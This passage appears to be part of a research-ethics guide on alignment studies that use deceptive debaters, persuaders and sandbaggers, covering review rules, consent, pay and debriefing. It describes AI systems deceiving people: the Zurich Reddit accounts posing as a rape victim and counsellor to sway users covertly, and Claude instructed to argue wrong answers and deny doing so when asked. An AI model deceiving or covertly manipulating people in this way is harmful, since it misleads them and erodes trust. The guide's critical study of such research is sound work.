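The advisory committee also suggested that "brief" should mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. This is advice and not part of the regulation. By that standard, a study in which a persuader argues for wrong answers for half an hour is brief, but one in which a debater does so over six months is not, even if each session is harmless.

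One study can include an instructed deceiver who knows everything and a target who knows very little, and the researcher has to analyse them separately. The study is exempt only if everyone's part in it qualifies. Here is how the main cases would probably come out:

| Participant | What they know beforehand | Exempt as a benign intervention? | What needs the most thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader who argues for wrong answers for half an hour | Everything | Probably | Whether some will find the task offensive |
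| Debater who does so for six months | Everything | Probably not, because it isn't brief | Effects that build up, and pressure to continue |
| Judge of one short debate who knows that one side may lie | The rules, but not who is lying | Probably | Whether the false claims concern health or money |
| Quiz taker told that a partner "may or may not be helpful" | Perhaps less than the researcher thinks | Doubtful | Whether this wording misleads people about the study |
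| Internet user who doesn't know there is a study | Nothing | No | Whether anything could justify doing without consent |

Some lies don't fit the exemption's wording neatly. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments, some containing bad arguments, and asked how logical they were. People and AI had written all the comments together, with the person in the lead. But 103 participants saw them labelled as human work, 103 as AI work, and 101 as AI work with human help. A researcher could argue that a false label is a deception about the "nature" of the research, or that it is only a deception about the materials, which is a good reason to let somebody else decide.

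The false label also had a large effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the flawed comments 3.35 for logic when they thought a human had written them, and 2.40 with no label. An IRB approved the study, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

Studies that aren't exempt can often get expedited review if they involve no more than minimal risk and belong to one of the types on an official list. The chair or another experienced member can then approve the study alone. A reviewer who doesn't approve it has to send it to the full board, because only the board can reject a study. The full board reviews studies at a meeting with more than half its members present, and a majority of those present has to approve.

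Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. Since people hear false claims every day, a researcher might argue that almost any falsehood qualifies. That argument works for a false claim about Darwin's ship, but less well for one tailored to someone's insecurities, which most people don't meet in an ordinary week. The standard also measures only harm, so meeting it doesn't settle whether participants have been wronged. Theft is part of daily life, for example, but that doesn't make it acceptable for a researcher to steal from participants.

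If the researcher wants to hide something from targets who haven't authorized deception, the board must agree to alter or waive informed consent. It can do so only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the change, and won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, the researcher must also show that anonymous information wouldn't work. Whenever appropriate, the researcher must give participants the missing information afterwards.

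When a board alters consent instead of waiving it, it may leave out some of the standard items on a consent form, such as part of the study's purpose. But it can't drop the general requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Most people would probably want to know that their partner's job is to mislead them about vaccines, while fewer would care if the subject were a fictional spy.

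For any study that isn't exempt, the board also has to find that the risks are as low as good design allows and are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. It is not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the results. In a deception study, the board may count knowledge that helps people supervise AI as a benefit, but the risk that someone will use the published tactics to train a more deceptive model is outside its review. The research team needs another reviewer for that risk, such as a colleague who works on misuse.

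HHS may soon loosen some of these rules. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, it says it is considering wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexibility over trivial changes to approved plans. According to Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, HHS had not published the wording of any new exemption by early October 2026. Until HHS changes the rule, researchers should plan around the current conditions.

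### What psychologists' codes add

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code limits deception in research. Even when a study meets the code's other conditions, psychologists may not deceive people about research that they could reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain any deception by the end of data collection. Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires them to take reasonable steps to correct participants' misconceptions and, if they learn that a procedure has harmed someone, to reduce the harm.

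Standard 8.07 doesn't directly restrict a study in which one participant lies to another and both know the rules. Standard 8.08 still applies, because a judge can leave the debate believing something false even if the researchers described it honestly.

The British Psychological Society's code distinguishes withholding some details of a hypothesis from deliberately giving people false information. Under its main test, deception is probably unacceptable if participants are likely to be angry or upset, or to object, when they learn the truth. A simple way to check is to describe the whole study to 20 people like the intended participants and ask how they would feel about having been in it. They may mispredict their own reactions, but if 15 of them said they would be angry, that would be a good reason to reconsider the deception.

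These codes bind psychologists, and many alignment researchers aren't psychologists. Ethics committees and journals still use them as a standard, so a computer scientist planning to deceive people should expect questions based on them.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025, a University of Zurich study went badly wrong even though it had gone through ethics review. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds.

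From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts, according to their draft findings, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a second AI model read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed that user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics to tailor the reply. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software waited at least ten minutes before posting, and the researchers told nobody on the forum that the replies came from AI.

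The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure none was harmful, which means they had approved these false life stories.

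The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers even misled their AI, telling it in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Liu and colleagues gave their AI persuader a similar assurance, but their quiz takers had at least agreed to be in a study.

It is less clear what the ethics committee had agreed to. The draft says that the university's committee approved the study. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that a faculty committee had reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization (Ho, 2025). One of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called this study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were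 "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee's advice included telling participants as much as possible and following the platform's rules. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments.

The forum's moderators also complained that the committee had considered arguments based on users' values, and that the researchers then switched to personalised ones without asking it again. If so, the committee never assessed the most intrusive part of the experiment. Personalisation also achieved very little. Personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time and other replies from the experiment 17%, a difference well within chance. Ordinary users' comments won them 3% of the time.

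On 26 April 2025 the moderators told the forum what had happened. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop arguing on the forum if they suspected they were arguing with bots. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks to be minimal and said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

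Reddit banned the accounts, which had posted 1,783 comments by The Decoder's count, and began making legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

The team argued that the question mattered and that telling users would have ruined the experiment. Both points have some force. If the Common Rule had applied, the second could have met the requirement that the study be impracticable with consent, but the other requirements are much harder to meet. Someone who posts about sexual assault and gets a reply from a supposed survivor may confide in it, which is more serious than being left with a false belief about Darwin. The draft includes no measure of distress, so the university's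 judgment that the risks were minimal was not based on measured outcomes.

These users had chosen a forum that bans AI comments, partly to avoid bots and liars, so it is a weak defense to say that Reddit is already full of both and the experiment added nothing to daily life. Thousands of other readers could also have been deceived by the invented stories, and they wouldn't have been covered even if everyone who posted an opinion had signed a consent form.

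The researchers also had better options than they implied. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and had worked with several. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. Such a test can't show whether a real user would have awarded a delta. A team that needed live reactions could have asked the moderators to help recruit users who agreed that some replies over the next month might come from AI. It could at least have kept the AI from posing as a victim.

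### What to put in the application

An application for a study with instructed deceivers should answer these questions, in words that a committee member who has never heard of scalable oversight can follow:

- What does each group know about the study and about the other groups?
- What may the deceivers say, and what is off limits? The committee needs their full instructions as well as the consent form. If an AI does the deceiving, it needs the AI's instructions too.
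- Why does the study need deliberate falsehoods, and would a made-up story do as well as a real medical question?
- How long will anyone spend deceiving, and what might it do to them? Most people seem to find an hour of it slightly uncomfortable, and a few object strongly.
- What might the targets believe afterwards, and could acting on it hurt them or anyone else?
- If the researcher hides something, how does the study meet each condition for authorized deception or for altering consent?
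- Who outside the study might come across the falsehoods, on a public website or in published data?
- Who can stop the study, and what would make them do it?
- Which changes will the researcher bring back to the committee before making them?

The most common fault in applications is probably describing the risks to judges in detail but mentioning none for debaters. Researchers can easily overlook debaters when asked about risks to participants, because they think of them as helpers. Calling debaters "staff" or "confederates" also keeps the committee from learning that 12 undergraduates will spend six months practising how to mislead people.

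Researchers can also claim too much for a study. An experiment with 60 people won't prevent an AI catastrophe, and a committee that thinks it might prevent one could accept almost any risk to participants. The researcher should say what the study will measure and who would use the results.

Applications also tend to describe the exchange the researcher hopes for, in which a persuader offers a weak argument and the quiz taker thinks it over. The committee should see the worst exchange the instructions allow. The researcher can run a few practice sessions with colleagues who know the plan, pay the persuaders for each success, and attach the nastiest transcript to the application.

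## Consent and the right to refuse

An ethics committee can approve a study, but only participants can agree to lie or to be lied to. They need to know what the researcher wants from them and have an easy way to say no. Someone who clicks "I consent" on a study described as "online discussion" hasn't agreed to spend half the session arguing for false answers.

### What deceivers and sandbaggers need to know

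Before agreeing, a debater or persuader should know that they will argue for answers they know are wrong, and roughly how often. "You may sometimes defend an assigned answer" is too vague if it means five questions out of ten, or several evenings a month until August. They should also know which subjects the questions will cover, because someone willing to lie about Darwin's ship may refuse to lie about vaccines.

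Participants asked to deceive need to know who the target is and what the researcher has told the target. Deceiving a stranger on the internet is different from deceiving a colleague who will be judging them again next week. The simplest approach is to copy the target's instructions word for word into the deceiver's briefing. The researcher will then notice any mismatch between the instructions and the briefing while writing them.

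Researchers also forget to ask debaters for permission to release transcripts. Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset for training AI models. A student might be comfortable misleading one judge for an afternoon but less comfortable helping a future model learn to mislead. Removing names may not conceal identities in a small group. The New York study had 19 participants, and its acknowledgements name nine of the hired debaters, so a colleague could probably guess who wrote some of the lies. Researchers should ask debaters separately whether they agree to the release and whether they want to be thanked publicly.

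Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, cites the case of an accomplice in a deceptive experiment who remained "doubtful and guilty" afterwards. One case can't show how common these feelings are, and a debater whose judge knows the rules has less to feel guilty about. But the case is a good reason to describe the job fully to people before they take it.

Participants asked to sandbag need to know that they will be doing badly on purpose and who will see their score. Showing a low score to an examiner who knows that some people are faking is very different from showing it to a coach or an employer. The researcher should also tell participants whether the score will stay attached to their name or platform account.

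### What targets need to know

Either a speaker or the researcher may mislead a target, and a target who agrees to be misled by one hasn't agreed to be misled by the other. In an open debate, only the speaker misleads the target, who is the judge, so the judge needs just one plain sentence saying that one debater is defending a wrong answer and may lie.

If researchers must also mislead participants, they can ask them to agree to this in advance, which is called authorized deception. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) recommends it for experiments in which researchers give people an inert treatment and call it a drug. The paper's model consent form tells participants that the researchers "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and that valid results depend on this. It also says that an independent committee has found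 the description of the major risks accurate, and that the researchers will explain everything at the end.

Actual consent forms tend to understate what participants will face. One amphetamine study warned people that some information "may be inaccurate", although its design required lying to some of them about which pill they were taking. Miller and colleagues call that warning an understatement at best. *Mental Training for Better Achievement* (2018), an experiment in Tübingen, warned participants that they might be "incompletely informed", then told some people doing a dummy exercise that their training was effective. The vague form used by Shen and colleagues warned only of mild persuasion, although their list of manipulative tactics included guilt, shame and gaslighting.

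Um thinks even the model form is too general, because people who agree to it don't know what they might be deceived about. He proposes two improvements. Researchers can list the possibilities without saying which applies, as in "this pill may be either active medication or a sugar pill", or they can name the subject of the deception and promise honesty about everything else. Poker players, for example, have agreed to bluffs about the cards in someone's hand but not to hidden cards. A debate with known rules already follows the first suggestion, and a persuasion study could easily follow both.

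Miller and colleagues cite two experiments that did not support the usual objection to authorized deception, which is that it makes participants suspicious and spoils the results. In a 1974 experiment, researchers falsely told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks. Students who had heard that a few experiments use deception were as anxious as the others, as measured by their own reports, pulse and breathing. In the 1986 experiment, 68 students read a transcript of a rape trial, and some received false information about the verdict. Half of the students had signed a form saying "you may be purposefully misinformed", and this did not affect how they assigned responsibility.

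These results are weaker than they look. With 34 students in each group, the second experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was large, about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Miller and colleagues also note that psychology students may expect deception whether or not anyone warns them. Both warnings described deception as a possibility, whereas the model form says that it is happening. In the older suspicion experiments, people usually ignored "might" but reacted to "will", so the recommended wording could well have a bigger effect than either warning tested.

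The evidence on enrolment is also limited. Researchers in one clinical study told patients that they were withholding details of its purpose, and recruited about as well as usual. But withholding a purpose is milder than stating a falsehood, so the result may not hold for studies that lie to participants. Miller and colleagues have a good reply to researchers who fear that disclosing deception will put off volunteers. People who decline after hearing about the deception didn't want to be deceived, and recruiting them by not telling them would be hard to defend.

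### Did the quiz takers agree to be lied to?

The quiz experiment with Claude as the AI persuader appears both in the paper by Liu and colleagues and in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described the quiz takers' consent very differently to Claude and to the quiz takers themselves. They told Claude that its partner had "provided full consent to play along in this game" and knew Claude might be steering them either way. They told quiz takers that a partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

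In the researchers' favour, the quiz takers had more than that phrase to go on, because they had also read a description of the study before agreeing. If it described the study as being about persuasion, a sensible reader could work out that an unhelpful partner might push the wrong answer. Claude's instructions were also written to get a model trained for honesty to play a liar, not to promise anybody anything. They falsely described the exercise as a "hypothetical scenario for demonstration purposes only", so perhaps they shouldn't be read as a record of what quiz takers had signed.

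However, the phrase also fits a partner who is merely ignorant. In discussing the study's limitations, Schoenegger and colleagues write that this general instruction was the only prior reason quiz takers had to discount what their partner said. Claude had also been told to say it was helping if a quiz taker asked which way it was steering. Unlike a poker player, a quiz taker who didn't know that lying was part of the game would have been asking a sincere question about the study and getting a false answer.

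I think the second case is stronger. The quoted warning shows that quiz takers agreed to receive advice that might be wrong, but not that they fully consented to being lied to. The consent form may have said more, and the researchers could settle the question by publishing it. The difference mattered because quiz takers whom Claude was misleading scored 15 percentage points lower than people working alone.

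One more sentence would have given quiz takers the missing information: "On each question, we have told your partner to steer you towards either the right answer or the wrong one." Claude's instructions were already written as if quiz takers knew this. With the added sentence, they still wouldn't have known which way they were being steered on any given question. But they might have been warier, and the study would then have measured how well people resist a partner they know may be lying.

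### Saying no

A participant may object to one topic, to arguing for any wrong answer, or to the whole study, and should be able to decline any of these without losing pay or standing. Researchers should ask about objections in private, before assigning roles, and shouldn't require a reason. Festinger and Carlsmith, by contrast, asked students face to face and on the spot to stand in for a missing assistant, which most people would find hard to refuse because the experimenter appeared to be in trouble.

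A committee's view of what most people would accept can't replace asking each person, because even if 19 people out of 20 don't mind, the twentieth still has the right to refuse. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* (2007) reports interviews in which potential participants mostly didn't think deception was wrong in itself, but reached no consensus on any of the researchers' proposals for handling it. Um adds that people are entitled to refuse for reasons that others find silly.

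Crowd workers can usually refuse by returning the task, but refusing is harder for students and employees. The student debaters whom Michael and colleagues hired were used to arguing assigned sides, so most were probably glad to have the work. But the three researchers who recruited and managed them also debated and judged, so a student who didn't want to argue for wrong answers would have had to tell a manager who might also be their next opponent.

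The study also ranked participants on three leaderboards, including one for debaters defending the wrong answer. If such a leaderboard is public, anyone can see who never appears on it, so a researcher who wants to keep refusals private should leave it out.

Someone outside the research team, such as a department administrator, could collect refusals and give the researchers only the schedule. Anyone who declines the dishonest role should get the same number of hours judging debates instead. This would also help the research by supplying judges who never debate. Lecturers shouldn't recruit from classes they mark, and students who take part for course credit need an equally long alternative way to earn it.

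Persuaders also need to be able to stop partway through a conversation. Stopping may leave the target believing something false, so the software should end the chat with a neutral message and show the target the right answer. Some persuaders will stop by confessing to the target. The researcher loses one conversation when this happens, but it isn't misconduct.

The target of a deception may want to withdraw only after learning about it. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (2025) describes an experiment in which students thought they were testing a party venue while actors portrayed warning signs of sexual assault. According to the paper, once participants know about the deception, researchers must remind them that they can still withdraw. This option gives people control over their data, but as Um points out, it can't restore their chance to refuse to take part.

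Researchers should explain the limits on withdrawing data at the start. Shen and colleagues let people withdraw their data at any point, but they also planned to share the de-identified data with other researchers, and copies that others have downloaded can't be recalled. Giving a date after which deletion is no longer possible is more honest. A debate transcript also contains other people's work, so the consent form should specify whether one person's withdrawal removes the whole transcript.

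A participant's job can change during a study that lasts several months. Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy format about four months into data collection and added AI debaters a month later. A student who had signed up to argue against an opponent could later be misleading a judge with no opponent to object, which is more effective deception and arguably less comfortable. Researchers should ask for consent again whenever the role, the subjects, the audience or the plans for the data change, and perhaps once a month in any case. They should ask, "Would you like to keep arguing for wrong answers, switch to judging, or stop?", because a second signature on the same form achieves little.

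### When the reluctant liars leave

A real right to refuse changes who is left in the study. Suppose 100 people volunteer as persuaders. Seventy don't mind lying and mislead their targets 40% of the time. The other 30 dislike it and succeed 20% of the time. If everyone takes part, the average is 34%. If the 30 refuse, the average rises to 40%. An AI persuader that succeeds 37% of the time would look worse than the human participants, even though it beats the average for all 100 volunteers.

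If 30 of 100 participants decline to deceive, pressuring them to stay would be wrong, and they might not try very hard anyway. The researcher can instead report how many declined and calculate how much their absence could change the result. If the other 70 succeed 40% of the time, the average for all 100 would be between 28% (if those who left would never have misled anyone) and 40% (if they would have done as well as the rest). A comparison between people and AI should report that whole range. Refusals matter less in a test of debate, because it needs strong liars and losing half-hearted ones probably makes it stricter.

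If participants can turn down a wrong answer after the researcher assigns it, people unwilling to lie will defend only right answers. The two sides will then differ in more than whether they are arguing honestly. Researchers can avoid most of this by letting volunteers cross topics off a list, and confirming that they would accept either side, before assigning sides at random. Participants can still stop later, but the researcher should count them as dropouts and not move them to the other side.

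### Wording that people can use

These texts assume particular studies, so the details will need changing. For a persuader:

> You will chat with another participant about ten questions on history and science. On about five of them, we will ask you to argue for an answer that we know is wrong, and you may say false things about the question to support it. Your partner knows that you might do this, but not when. We will publish the chats without names, and people may use them to train AI systems. You can skip any question, or stop at any time, without giving a reason.

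For a sandbagger:

> You will take a programming test twice. The second time, we may ask you to score lower than you could and to avoid making this obvious. Three examiners will see your answers, but not your name, and will try to work out who was holding back. They will know that some people were holding back. We will not give your score to anyone else in a form that identifies you.

For a target whose partner may lie:

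> On each question, we have told your partner to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Your partner may lie to you about the question, but not about the study, your pay or your right to stop. We will give you the right answers when you finish.

For a target whom the researcher will also mislead:

> Something we tell you about the people or AI systems in this study is untrue. We need to do this to get valid results. Everything we tell you about the risks, your pay and your data is true. Before you leave, we will explain what was untrue, and you can then ask us to delete your answers.

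The last text tells participants where to look for the trick, which is the drawback of Um's advice. If a pilot shows that this ruins the study, the researcher can use the more general wording from Miller and colleagues instead. Whichever version they use, researchers should have a few people explain it in their own words, as Materia did with the instructions for sandbaggers.

### Limits on what people may say

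Consent forms can only describe the falsehoods researchers have anticipated. The statement pool for Schoenegger and colleagues' follow-up experiment included the claim that drug companies and the US regulator have suppressed a cure for cancer. A quiz taker with cancer could have had to discuss that claim with an AI persuader instructed to make it believable.

The pool also included the true statement that the US Public Health Service had lied for more than 40 years about treating black men with syphilis. A persuader assigned to deceive on that question would have had to convince the quiz taker that this never happened. Screening only the false statements for harmful content would miss this, so it is worth checking what the persuader will have to argue for every item.

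An ordinary study of persuasion or debate should rule out false medical advice, and false advice about safety, law or money that somebody might act on. It should also rule out claims about real private people, including the other participants. A made-up story avoids nearly all of these problems. A study of health misinformation can't avoid false medical claims, so its consent form should mention health specifically and let people decline that subject.

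Nobody should lie about the study itself. Participants who are being deceived need a way to ask a serious question and get a true answer, such as a button that pauses the chat and contacts the researcher. Otherwise, a participant who asks whether they can leave has to rely on a partner instructed to mislead them.

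## Paying people who deceive and people who are deceived

Pay can make it hard for people to refuse a task, even when they are free to do so. It also affects how much an experiment can show, because people asked to deceive may not try very hard if they gain nothing by succeeding. But if researchers reward success, they are paying people to deceive others effectively, sometimes at the target's expense.

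Schoenegger and colleagues paid for success in the quiz experiment because earlier comparisons of people with AI had offered human persuaders nothing, or as little as 50 cents per success, which may have made people look worse at persuasion than they are. At New York University, Michael and colleagues also wanted skilled liars but relied on points.

### Points and prizes

Judges' hourly pay in New York didn't depend on their scores, but the researchers ranked debaters and judges on the leaderboards by average score. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A probability of 1 scores 0, the maximum, while 0.9 scores −0.15, 0.5 scores −1, and 0.1 scores −3.32.

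A similar formula scored judges on the probability they gave to the right answer and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. This formula rewards judges for reporting their doubt honestly. If a judge thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% scores −0.88 on average, while claiming 95% scores −1.35, because the penalty for being confidently wrong is so large. Debaters had no penalty for extra rounds, because it might have led a debater who expected to lose to argue badly just to finish sooner.

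The logarithm encourages dishonest debaters to be cautious. A debater who leaves the judge undecided at 50% scores −1, while one who tells a bold lie with an even chance of moving the judge to 90% or 10% averages −1.74. Anyone trying to climb the leaderboard should therefore prefer confusing the judge to risking exposure. Researchers who want to test bold lies could use the judge's probability as the score instead, because both strategies would then average 0.5.

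One advantage of points is that nobody's income depends on them. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, but a judge who declared the answer a toss-up at the start would have scored −1. If pay had followed the score, these judges would have earned more on average by doing that than by listening to the consultant. But points may not motivate people enough. A quarter of the debates that judges got wrong had ended after a single round, and Michael and colleagues suspect that judges found another round too much effort.

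In the quiz experiment, the £5 fee came to roughly £10.12 an hour in every role. The £10 prizes went to the top 50 of the 354 persuaders, the top 50 of the 708 quiz takers with a partner, and the top 25 of the 180 who worked alone. About one in seven persuaders won a prize, the same rate as for solo quiz takers, but only one in 14 of the quiz takers with a partner did, and they were the people exposed to lies.

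Ranked prizes encourage risk-taking. Finishing 51st pays the same as finishing last, so a persuader in the middle of the field loses no money by trying an outrageous claim. Because every persuader competed for the prizes, the experiment can't show whether the prizes encouraged such claims or made anyone try harder.

A researcher could test whether prizes affect how often persuaders mislead people by offering prizes to half the persuaders and paying the others an extra £1.41 each, the average value of a prize in the quiz experiment. This would cost the same. If both groups misled people equally often, the researcher would have little reason to pay for successful lies.

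### What a misled quiz taker loses

Suppose a quiz taker faces ten questions, with a partner who is truthful on five and deceptive on the other five. Compared with the quiz taker working alone, a human persuader adds 5 × 0.078 = 0.39 right answers when truthful and removes the same number when deceptive, for a net effect of zero. Claude adds 5 × 0.122 = 0.61 right answers when truthful and removes 5 × 0.151 = 0.76 when deceptive, a net loss of about 0.15, which is small enough to be due to chance.

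The table assumes that a coin toss decides whether the partner lies on each question and that every lie causes the average loss. Participants who happen to get mostly deceptive questions lose more.

| Deceptive questions out of ten | Chance of this draw | Change in right answers with a human persuader | Change in right answers with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | +0.47 | +0.67 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 0 | −0.15 |
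| 8 | 4.4% | −0.47 | −0.96 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −0.78 | −1.51 |

Suppose the researchers had replaced the quiz takers' prizes with 10p for each right answer. Quiz takers with a partner got about seven questions right, so this would have cost about £490, almost the same as the £500 in prizes. Someone whom Claude misled on eight questions would lose about 10p on average, or 96p if each answer were worth £1. Some would lose much more than the average, such as someone who knew every answer but whose partner talked them out of half.

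The obvious remedy, paying for every deceptive question as if the quiz taker had got it right, would give a quiz taker who knew the rule a reason to follow their partner every time, because they would be paid whether or not the partner was lying.

A better top-up is a flat 10p for each deceptive question, whatever the quiz taker answers. A right answer still earns 10p more than a wrong one, and nobody earns less than they would have by resisting every lie without the top-up. With an average of five deceptive questions each, this would cost £354 for 708 quiz takers, less than 5% of the roughly £7,460 the study paid in fees and prizes. The researchers could announce the top-up beforehand, because it doesn't reveal which questions are deceptive.

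A small top-up can't compensate someone who misses a £10 prize because of a lie. Researchers who want to keep prizes should rank quiz takers only against others who had the same kind of partner and the same number of deceptive questions.

### Whether higher pay blinds people to risk

Ethics committees often worry about undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that it leads people to make a bad choice. Canada's research ethics policy, as quoted in *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research*, warns against incentives that encourage "reckless disregard of risks". Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, point out that people also use the term for other problems. A large payment might tempt people to hide facts that would exclude them from a study, or lead them to take part against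 their will because they can't turn down the money.

The best test of the worry about risk is *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (2024), in which Ambuehl offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat crickets, mealworms and silkworm pupae. Most could first choose between a video in favour of eating insects and one against it. Among these students, the higher offer raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81% to 89%, and the share of offers accepted from 38% to 71%.

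So money did bias what people wanted to hear. Ambuehl then made the students look at, touch and smell the insects before stating the lowest price they would now accept to eat them. If someone had agreed to eat an insect for $30 but now wanted $45, Ambuehl counted the agreement as a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. When Ambuehl estimated the students' true prices another way, higher pay increased losses as well as gains. But with either method, he found no reason to allow the $3 offer and forbid the $30 one, however heavily he weighted the losses.

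A second experiment, in which 406 people decided whether to risk losing money, led to the same conclusion. The Hospitalist reported that when Scott Halpern of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues offered payments in real clinical trials, the money didn't appear to make people accept more risk or to attract mainly poorer people. Those trials were low-risk, as most debate and quiz studies are.

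People may not know how much they will dislike lying on assignment until they try it, as with eating insects. Researchers could let persuaders argue for one wrong answer in a practice chat with a team member, then ask whether they still want the job. Anyone who says no should keep the full fee.

Researchers can also reduce the temptation to hide facts. Someone with depression who needs £8 might tick "no" on a health questionnaire that screens out people who are unwell. If researchers pay everyone who completes the questionnaire, whatever they answer, that person loses less money by telling the truth. Al and colleagues cite evidence that larger payments may not increase this kind of concealment, but they consider the matter unsettled.

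### Buying a lie from someone who objects

Some ethicists think pay can hardly ever be too high once a committee has properly reviewed the study. Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer* argues that if a study is reasonable to join without payment, adding money can't make it unreasonable. This is a good answer to the worry about risk, but it doesn't help someone who may understand the risks perfectly, thinks lying is wrong, and does it anyway because they need the rent money. Ambuehl's experiments don't settle this case either, since they measured whether people's choices served their interests and left autonomy and consent to later research.

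Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Do Incentives Matter*, think incentives are usually acceptable but become troubling in some cases, such as when the participant depends on the researcher or has a strong objection of principle that only a large payment would overcome. It is an ordinary bargain to pay £5 to a persuader who finds lying mildly unpleasant, but a researcher has no good reason to pay a bonus to overcome a persuader's belief that lying is wrong.

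The quiz prizes probably led to few lies of this kind, because they were small and also rewarded truthful persuasion. They still put people who refused to lie at a disadvantage. Deceptive human persuaders caused about 0.39 extra wrong answers over five questions, so someone who quietly declined to lie would have given up about 0.4 successes out of ten. This average loss is small, but it could easily decide who finishes in the top 50. Researchers could avoid this disadvantage by ranking persuaders on their success rate over the questions they agreed to argue.

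Al and colleagues suggest provisionally capping incentives at about €100 until researchers know more, and watching for unusually high rates of regret or dropout. They also argue that clinical trials need a stricter standard than ordinary work, partly because participants let others use their bodies and need no particular skill. Persuaders are closer to ordinary workers, since persuasion takes skill and nobody is testing anything on them. Their targets have more in common with trial participants, so researchers should be more careful about using money to recruit people who will be deceived than people who will deceive.

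Low pay also risks exploiting participants. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* warns that researchers can recruit people for small payments where they have few other ways to earn cash. Al and colleagues address this by separating compensation for time and inconvenience from incentives, which are extra money meant only to attract participants. Underpaying people for their time can exploit them, but nobody is entitled to an incentive.

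Researchers should pay people properly for the hours they spend lying, being lied to and being debriefed, and offer only small prizes for winning. They should list the two kinds of payment separately in the ethics application. The Hastings Center's *Attitudes Vary about Payments to Research Participants* (2012) reported that most ethics-board members and other research ethics professionals in a US survey worried about payment but disagreed about what coercion and undue influence meant.

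### What everyone should be paid

Honest and dishonest roles should have the same base pay, because a higher rate for lying would put pressure on the people who most want to refuse. If the dishonest role is unpleasant enough to merit £12 an hour, the researcher can pay everyone £12. Hourly pay is also fairer than a fee per debate, because dishonest debaters in New York often took longer to write their speeches. Underpaying liars wouldn't protect them, and if Festinger and Carlsmith's result holds up, a small fee may even leave people believing more of what they said.

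People who refuse to tell a lie or leave partway through should receive the full base fee. In Ambuehl's study, students who agreed to eat an insect and then backed out, as five did, lost $20 of their $35 completion payment. The penalty made sense there because the experiment depended on students meaning what they agreed to, but a persuasion study doesn't need one. *Paying Research Participants* argues that an offer of payment is never coercion, but threatening to take back money that someone already expects looks much more like it.

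Some people will take the money and leave at once. If a tenth of the 354 persuaders had done this, the quiz experiment would have spent about £175 on people who provided no data, which is a reasonable price for giving participants a real right to refuse. The partners they leave behind should get the full fee plus the average bonus, since they did nothing wrong.

Researchers should pay participants for debriefing because it is part of the work. At the quiz experiment's hourly rate, a ten-minute debriefing would cost £1.69 per person, or about £2,100 for all 1,242 participants. That would add more than a quarter to the study's payments, so researchers need to budget for it from the start. They should offer the same payment to people who left early, who may need the explanation most. The payment shouldn't depend on what participants say in the debriefing, because those who must sound satisfied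 to get paid have a reason to hide that they're upset.

Annotators who regularly rate misleading outputs need a living wage more than they need a bonus. Paying them per task penalizes careful checking. If a 15-minute task pays $3.75, based on a rate of $15 an hour, an annotator who spends half an hour looking for the error earns only $7.50 an hour. Bonuses for speed also penalize careful checking, and with bonuses for accuracy, annotators earn less when they are fooled.

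Employers should pay for all the time annotators spend working, including training, research and tasks they hand back because they can't judge them. Anyone who doesn't want to work on deliberately misleading material should get the same number of hours on other tasks. Otherwise, an annotator who depends on the job can't refuse without losing income.

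## Debriefing and follow-up

Debriefing is meant to tell participants what the researchers did and to undo its effects. A paragraph is often enough for the explanation, but undoing the effects is harder because people can go on believing something after they learn that the evidence for it was invented.

### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

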